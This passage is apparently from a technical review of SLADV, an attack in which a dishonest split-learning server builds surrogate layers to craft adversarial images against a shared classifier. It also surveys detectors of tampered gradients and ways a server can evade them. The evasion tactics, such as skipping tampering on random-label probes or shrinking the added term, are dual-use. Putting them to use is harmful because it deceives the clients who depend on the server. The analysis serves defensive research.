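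Having some of the target's exact weights therefore does not guarantee a better attack. With a complete surrogate, the attacker can compute a usable direction through every stage of the calculation. If the surrogate's architecture is similar to the target's, that direction may be closer to g than one based on only part of the target.

### The comparisons side by side

The table lists selected results. The rows use different targets, attacks and measures of success, so only the entries in the last two columns of the same row are comparable.

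| Study and target | Part known | Replacement for the rest | Budget per pixel | Partial access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queyrut and colleagues, ResNet-56 | All but the first layers | Random upsampling | 0.031 | 18.7% fooled | 100% fooled |
| Queyrut and colleagues, ViT-L/16 | All but the first layers | Random upsampling | 0.031 | 0.8% fooled | 98.8% fooled |
| Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues, robust ResNet50 | First quarter of the backbone | Small classifiers | 16/255 | 55.5% accuracy | 27.3% accuracy |
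| Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues, ResNet50, targeted | First quarter of the backbone | Small classifiers | Not stated | 0.14% in chosen class | 94.30% in chosen class |
| Yan and Tian, VGG16 | First half | None; amplifies the perturbation in known layers | 10/255 | 67.10% changed | 93.40% changed |
| Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues, ResNet50 | None | Complete Wide-ResNet101 | Not stated | 8.71% accuracy | 0.68% accuracy |
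| Fan and colleagues, ResNet18 | Middle layers | Shadow input layers and feature displacement | 0.3, scale and norm unclear | 29.86-point accuracy drop | Not reported |

None of these studies runs both a white-box attack and an attack that uses only the middle layers on the same target. They all use image classifiers, so they provide no figures for language models split across several machines.

Results for attackers without the later layers, and Arakelyan and colleagues' attacks with a public backbone, suggest that an untargeted attack can be nearly as effective without F3. But those attackers usually have the exact first layers, whereas SLADV's server has to imitate them.

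Pelta's results show how much a poor substitute for F1 can weaken an attack, but they give neither an upper nor a lower bound on SLADV's success. Pelta's attacker uses a random substitute for F1, while SLADV's server trains one. But Pelta's attacker has the exact loss gradient at o1, while SLADV's server has only the gradient of a cosine similarity, computed from estimated activations.

An experimenter could separate the two problems by running four attacks on one target with the same budget and number of steps. The first would use the real F1 and F3, the second would replace only F1, the third would replace only F3, and the fourth would replace both. The fourth attack might lose more effectiveness than the second and third combined, because an error in F1′ also changes the activations at which the attacker evaluates F2.

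## What the owners of the hidden layers can do

The clients hold F1, F3, the data and the labels. They can try to stop SLADV at three points: when the server alters the gradient it returns, when it learns from o1, and when the finished model receives a perturbed image. Fan and colleagues tested no defences. Most of the evidence on defences comes from research on servers that steal training data, so it applies only indirectly to perturbed inputs.

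### Noticing an altered gradient

Fan and colleagues claim that clients cannot detect the tampering from the returned gradients alone. By the time their paper appeared in July 2023, however, other researchers had proposed three ways for clients to detect a dishonest server from these gradients, none of which the paper cites.

All three detectors are designed to detect training hijacking, in which the server abandons the shared task and trains the clients' layers for its own purpose, as in FSHA. SLADV's server alters training less, because it keeps training the real classifier and only adds a second term to the gradient. Neither the detectors' developers nor Fan and colleagues tested any of the detectors against this alteration.

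Monitoring accuracy would not help much, because clients have no honest run to compare with and weak tampering caused no visible loss.

#### Random labels as a probe

In *SplitGuard*, Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021) propose that the client occasionally send a "fake" batch with random labels. If the server is honest, the gradients for this batch should be larger than usual and point in a different direction, because the labels contradict what the model has learned. A hijacking server uses a loss that ignores the labels, so its gradients should look the same as those for regular batches.

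The client collects fake and regular gradients and splits the regular ones into two random halves. Let θ_f be the angle between the sum of the fake gradients and the sum of the regular ones, and d_f the difference between their average lengths. Let θ_r and d_r be the same quantities for the two regular halves. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the test statistic is

S = (θ_f d_f − θ_r d_r) / (d_f + d_r).

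The client converts S to a score between 0 and 1, using 1/(1 + e^(−7S)) in the main tests. If the fake gradients differ clearly from the regular ones (θ_f = 1 radian, d_f = 3) and the regular halves differ little from each other (θ_r = 0.2 radians, d_r = 1), S is 0.7 and the score is 0.99. If the fake gradients differ from the regular ones only as much as the halves differ from each other, S is 0 and the score is 0.5.

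Erdoğan and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.9 and tried several decision rules. The fast rule uses only the latest score. The voting rule averages the scores in groups of five and raises an alarm if most of the averages are too low. Every rule detected FSHA in all 100 attacked runs on each dataset. The table gives the number of false alarms in 100 honest runs, and how much of the first pass through the training data was complete when the client detected the attack.

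| Dataset | False alarms, fast rule (%) | Progress at detection, fast rule (%) | False alarms, voting rule (%) | Progress at detection, voting rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 1.6 | 0 | 55 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9 | 1.6 | 0 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 11 | 2 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90 | 12 | 11 | 65 |

On CIFAR-100, the fast rule wrongly flags nearly every honest server, so its perfect detection rate means little. Even at a false-alarm rate of 2%, ten clients running the test independently would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

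The test adds little training time. A pass through CIFAR-10 took 24.16 seconds with SplitGuard and 19.73 without it, and the fake batches caused no consistent loss of accuracy.

In one experiment closer to SLADV, the server returned gradients of the average of the FSHA and classification losses, and all the rules again detected every attack. But a data thief cannot make its share of the gradient very small. When the FSHA loss had a weight of 0.01, the pictures recovered by the time of detection looked random. SLADV gained from tampering at α = 0.01, so it may benefit from much weaker tampering than FSHA needs, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

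Erdoğan and colleagues thought a server could mix the losses only in vanilla split learning, where it sees the labels. SLADV shows that a U-shaped server can do it too, because the gradient ∇L it receives already depends on the labels.

#### How a server can evade the probe

Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, designed an attack called SplitSpy to evade SplitGuard. The server also trains an honest model and uses it to find the samples with the largest prediction errors, which are probably the ones with random labels. It returns honest gradients for these samples and hijacking gradients for the rest. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, SplitSpy's scores were in the same range as an honest server's.

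For U-shaped split learning, Fu and colleagues suggest that the server first infer the labels with a separate attack. SLADV's server may not need to do this, because a batch with random labels has a high loss and usually a large ∇L, which the client sends to the server. The server could leave out its added term whenever ∇L is unusually large. It would make some mistakes early in training, when regular batches also have large gradients.

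#### Comparing gradients by label

Fu and colleagues' own detector, Gradients Scrutinizer, measures how similar gradients are to each other, without using false labels. When a model learns to classify, the gradients of two images with the same label tend to be more similar than those of two images with different labels. The client knows the labels, so it can compute the cosine similarity for every pair of gradients in a batch and compare the same-label pairs with the different-label pairs.

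The detector combines three measures:

- The gap between the average similarity of same-label pairs and that of different-label pairs.
- The extent to which the ranges of the two groups overlap, after removing the extreme values.
- The error left after fitting a quadratic curve to each group's average over the course of training, since hijacked training is usually less stable.

A large gap, little overlap and a small error give a high score, and the client stops training if the score falls below 0.49. Fu and colleagues chose this threshold and the other settings on Fashion-MNIST, then used them unchanged on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. On all four, the client detected FSHA at step 59, the first step at which the detector could make a decision. It also detected SplitSpy. The model loses no accuracy because the client only observes. However, the measures are less reliable with small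 batches.

Fu and colleagues also tested a server that mixes honest and hijacking gradients. With 80% of the weight on the honest gradient, the detector still detected the attack early. On MNIST and CelebA the server looked honest at first, but the honest gradient shrank faster than the hijacking one, and the hijacking gradient eventually dominated. SLADV's added term doesn't shrink, so it might also become easier to detect as training proceeds.

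The detector's theoretical justification is weaker than Fu and colleagues suggest. A gradient from a loss without labels still depends on the activations, which may differ between classes, so its average need not be the same for every class, contrary to their argument. SLADV's added term points from the shadow layers' output towards o1, so images of the same class could receive similar additions. Together with the honest part, these additions might preserve enough of a gap to avoid an alarm.

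#### Learning what honest gradients look like

*SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) has the client briefly train a complete network on a small part of its data, such as 1%. The client records the gradients that reach its layers and later checks whether the server's gradients resemble them.

This check uses the local outlier factor, a standard measure of how isolated a point is. The factor is roughly the density of points around a gradient's nearest neighbours divided by the density around the gradient itself. A value near 1 is normal. If the neighbours are typically a distance of 1 from the points around them, and the new gradient is a distance of 3 from its neighbours, the factor is about 3. The client raises an alarm when most gradients in a recent window are outliers.

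According to the abstract, there were almost no false alarms in tests on data-stealing and backdoor attacks. The client has to be able to train the whole network for a short time, but many clients use split learning because they lack the computing power to do that. A 1% sample could also be too small. In Fan and colleagues' set-up, each client has 4,000 images, so 1% would be 40 images, fewer than in a typical batch.

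SplitOut is not designed for a particular attack, so it might detect SLADV's alteration if the added term is large compared with normal variation. A server could respond by lowering α. As of April 2026, *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) described the same three detectors as defences against forged gradients that let a server reconstruct private inputs.

#### Checking the server with a zero gradient

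The chain rule could provide a simpler test, which none of these detectors uses. In U-shaped split learning, the client computes ∇L itself, and an honest server returns J2ᵀ∇L. If the client sends zeros instead of ∇L, an honest server would return zeros, whatever the weights of F2. A server that follows SLADV's algorithm would return αg2, which has length α. The client would need neither F2 nor extra data, and would lose only one training round.

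The server could evade this test by recognising the zeros, or by scaling its added term in proportion to the honest gradient. The client could then submit the same activations in two rounds, once with ∇L and once with −∇L. The honest responses would nearly cancel, apart from small changes in F2 between rounds, while the added terms would tend to add up. A server that recognised the repeated activations could again behave honestly. These tests have not been tried in practice, but they show that a client can sometimes detect a wrong gradient even when it cannot recompute the right one.

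Detection would remove only part of the threat, because a server that always returned correct gradients would pass every test, and SLADV lowered accuracy even without tampering.

### Hiding the activations

To stop a server that only observes, the clients have to limit what it learns from o1. Keeping more layers private makes F1 harder to imitate, but the server still sees every activation. Cryptography can hide the activations while letting the server process them.

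#### Two servers with half a function each

*Make Split, not Hijack* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2024) combines vanilla split learning with function secret sharing. *Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) extends the method to U-shaped split learning. Both protocols replace the single server with two servers that must not share information.

The client adds a random mask to o1 before sending it. Each server receives the masked activations and a share of the function to compute, and the client adds their answers to get the result. For example, suppose the client wants to multiply 5 by 3, with all arithmetic wrapping around at 100. It picks the mask 20 and sends 25 to both servers. Neither server can work out the 5 from the 25 and its share of the function. One server's share is x + 30, which gives 55, and the other's is 2x + 10, which gives 60. The client adds these to get 115, which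 wraps around to 15.

In the 2025 protocol, the servers use function shares for the ReLU steps and another cryptographic technique for the fully connected layers. The client runs the output layer itself and sends the encrypted loss to the servers.

SLADV would then lack the activations it needs to compute the similarity loss. The servers might not have a usable copy of F2 either. According to the abstract of *Make Split, not Hijack*, the servers work only with shares of the function and cannot access the original. If the function includes the weights, neither server alone would have the middle layers that SLADV needs.

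The protection depends on the servers not colluding, because they could recover what the protocol hides by pooling their shares. The 2025 protocol also assumes that a corrupted server follows the rules and only tries to learn from what it receives, so its guarantee does not cover a server that tampers. Because the client adds the two answers together, one server might be able to shift the result by changing its own answer, but it could not target a particular o1.

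The 2024 protocol reached more than 96% accuracy on MNIST, an easy dataset, matching the unencrypted models. Compared with running the whole network under function secret sharing, split learning cut communication by more than half and training time by a factor of more than seven. Clients would have to weigh the overhead relative to ordinary split learning, which these figures do not include. Khan and colleagues tested the U-shaped protocol with two convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR. It matched the 2024 protocol's accuracy with a comparable amount of communication.

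Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data, needs only one server but is even slower. Khan and colleagues describe an improved protocol of this kind, but say that its training time and communication overhead still make it hard to use. Its server runs a single fully connected layer, while SLADV's server runs 15 layers.

The security analyses in both papers concern the theft of data or labels. They do not measure whether the protocols make the finished model harder to fool.

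#### Adding noise

A simpler option is for the client to add noise, either to the activations before sending them or to the gradients it receives. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* describes the second method, in which the client limits the length of each gradient, adds random noise and then updates its layers. Limiting the length does not remove SLADV's added term, because it shrinks that term and the rest of the gradient by the same factor.

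Adding noise to the gradients mainly delays a hijacking attack. In the SplitGuard paper, Erdoğan and colleagues quote an earlier study's conclusion that "DP can at most delay FSHA convergence." DP is differential privacy, a formal method of adding noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. They suggest combining DP with detection, since the delay gives the client longer to notice the attack. Khan and colleagues report that DP also greatly reduced model accuracy in earlier split learning experiments.

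Adding noise to the activations may not hinder SLADV much. If the noise averages zero and does not depend on the images, it only adds a constant to the squared version of SLADV's similarity loss, so the shadow layers keep the same best solution. Training becomes noisier, but the server can average over many rounds. An attacker who uses a discriminator could add the same kind of noise to the shadow layers' output before comparing the two collections. This may partly explain why noise is a weak defence against an attacker that imitates F1, though no experiment has measured the effect of noise on SLADV. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* found that SDAR, which steals data and labels without altering gradients, was robust to the countermeasures it tested.

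### Training the model to resist perturbations

The defences so far try to keep the server from building a good surrogate. Adversarial training instead makes the target harder to fool, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. For each batch, the clients look for perturbations that raise the loss and then train the model to classify the perturbed images correctly:

minimum over the weights of the average of [maximum over δ of L(F(x + δ), y)].

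In U-shaped split learning, neither the client nor the server can compute these perturbations alone. Each PGD step takes the same four messages as a training round, but the client backpropagates the returned gradient through F1 to the pixels and updates δ instead of the weights. Only the client has the perturbed image and the full input gradient.

With ten PGD steps followed by one weight update, a batch takes 44 messages instead of four, and both sides do about eleven times as much computation. The server also receives activations for several versions of the same image, which may help it imitate F1.

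The clients would also depend on the server they are defending against. If it returned misleading gradients during the PGD steps, they would find only weak perturbations and train the model to resist those. They could discover this after the handover, when they have all three parts and can run a white-box attack on the finished model.

We don't know how much robustness this would give against SLADV, because Fan and colleagues attacked only ordinary models. The closest evidence comes from classifiers that Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues trained to withstand universal perturbations. An attacker without the later layers still lowered the classifiers' accuracy considerably at twice the perturbation budget used in training, but they were trained without a split.

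Adversarial training can also make a model a better surrogate for attacking other models, according to research from December 2025. A server holding F2 from such a model might therefore use it to attack other classifiers, including ordinary ones that the same clients deploy. No one has tested whether the middle layers retain this advantage without the original F1 and F3. Even if they did, the server's own target would be harder to fool than an ordinary model, so adversarial training could make SLADV either more or less effective overall.

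### Retraining after the handover

Once the server has delivered F2, the clients can keep training the model without the server. The shadow layers would then imitate an outdated F1, and SLADV's server could not update them because it would no longer receive o1.

However, retraining helps only if it changes how the complete model responds to the pixels, and changing the weights doesn't guarantee that. For example, if the clients reorder the channels of o1 and rearrange the first layer of F2 to match, both parts change, but the complete model gives the same output for every image. The server's old surrogate and perturbations therefore work as well as before.

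If the clients retrain F1 and F3 but keep F2 fixed, the new F1 still has to produce activations that F2 can use, which limits how much it can differ from the old one. Keeping F2 fixed also saves little computation, because the clients still have to backpropagate through F2 to train F1. Retraining all three parts allows a larger change and also makes the server's copy of F2 outdated, but the clients then have to update the whole network themselves.

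Evidence from other attacks suggests that even changing all the weights may not be enough. Miller and Vosoughi's perturbations transferred well to separately trained targets, although their attacker had labelled data and a complete surrogate. Arakelyan and colleagues' backbone attack also remained fairly effective against fully retrained networks.

The clients could make better use of this stage by adding adversarial training. They would hold every layer, so they could compute exact input gradients without the server. They could also train against perturbations from their own imitation of SLADV. No published result shows how much of SLADV's accuracy drop would remain after either kind of retraining. An experimenter could measure this by saving the server's perturbations at the handover and reapplying them after each later pass through the training data.
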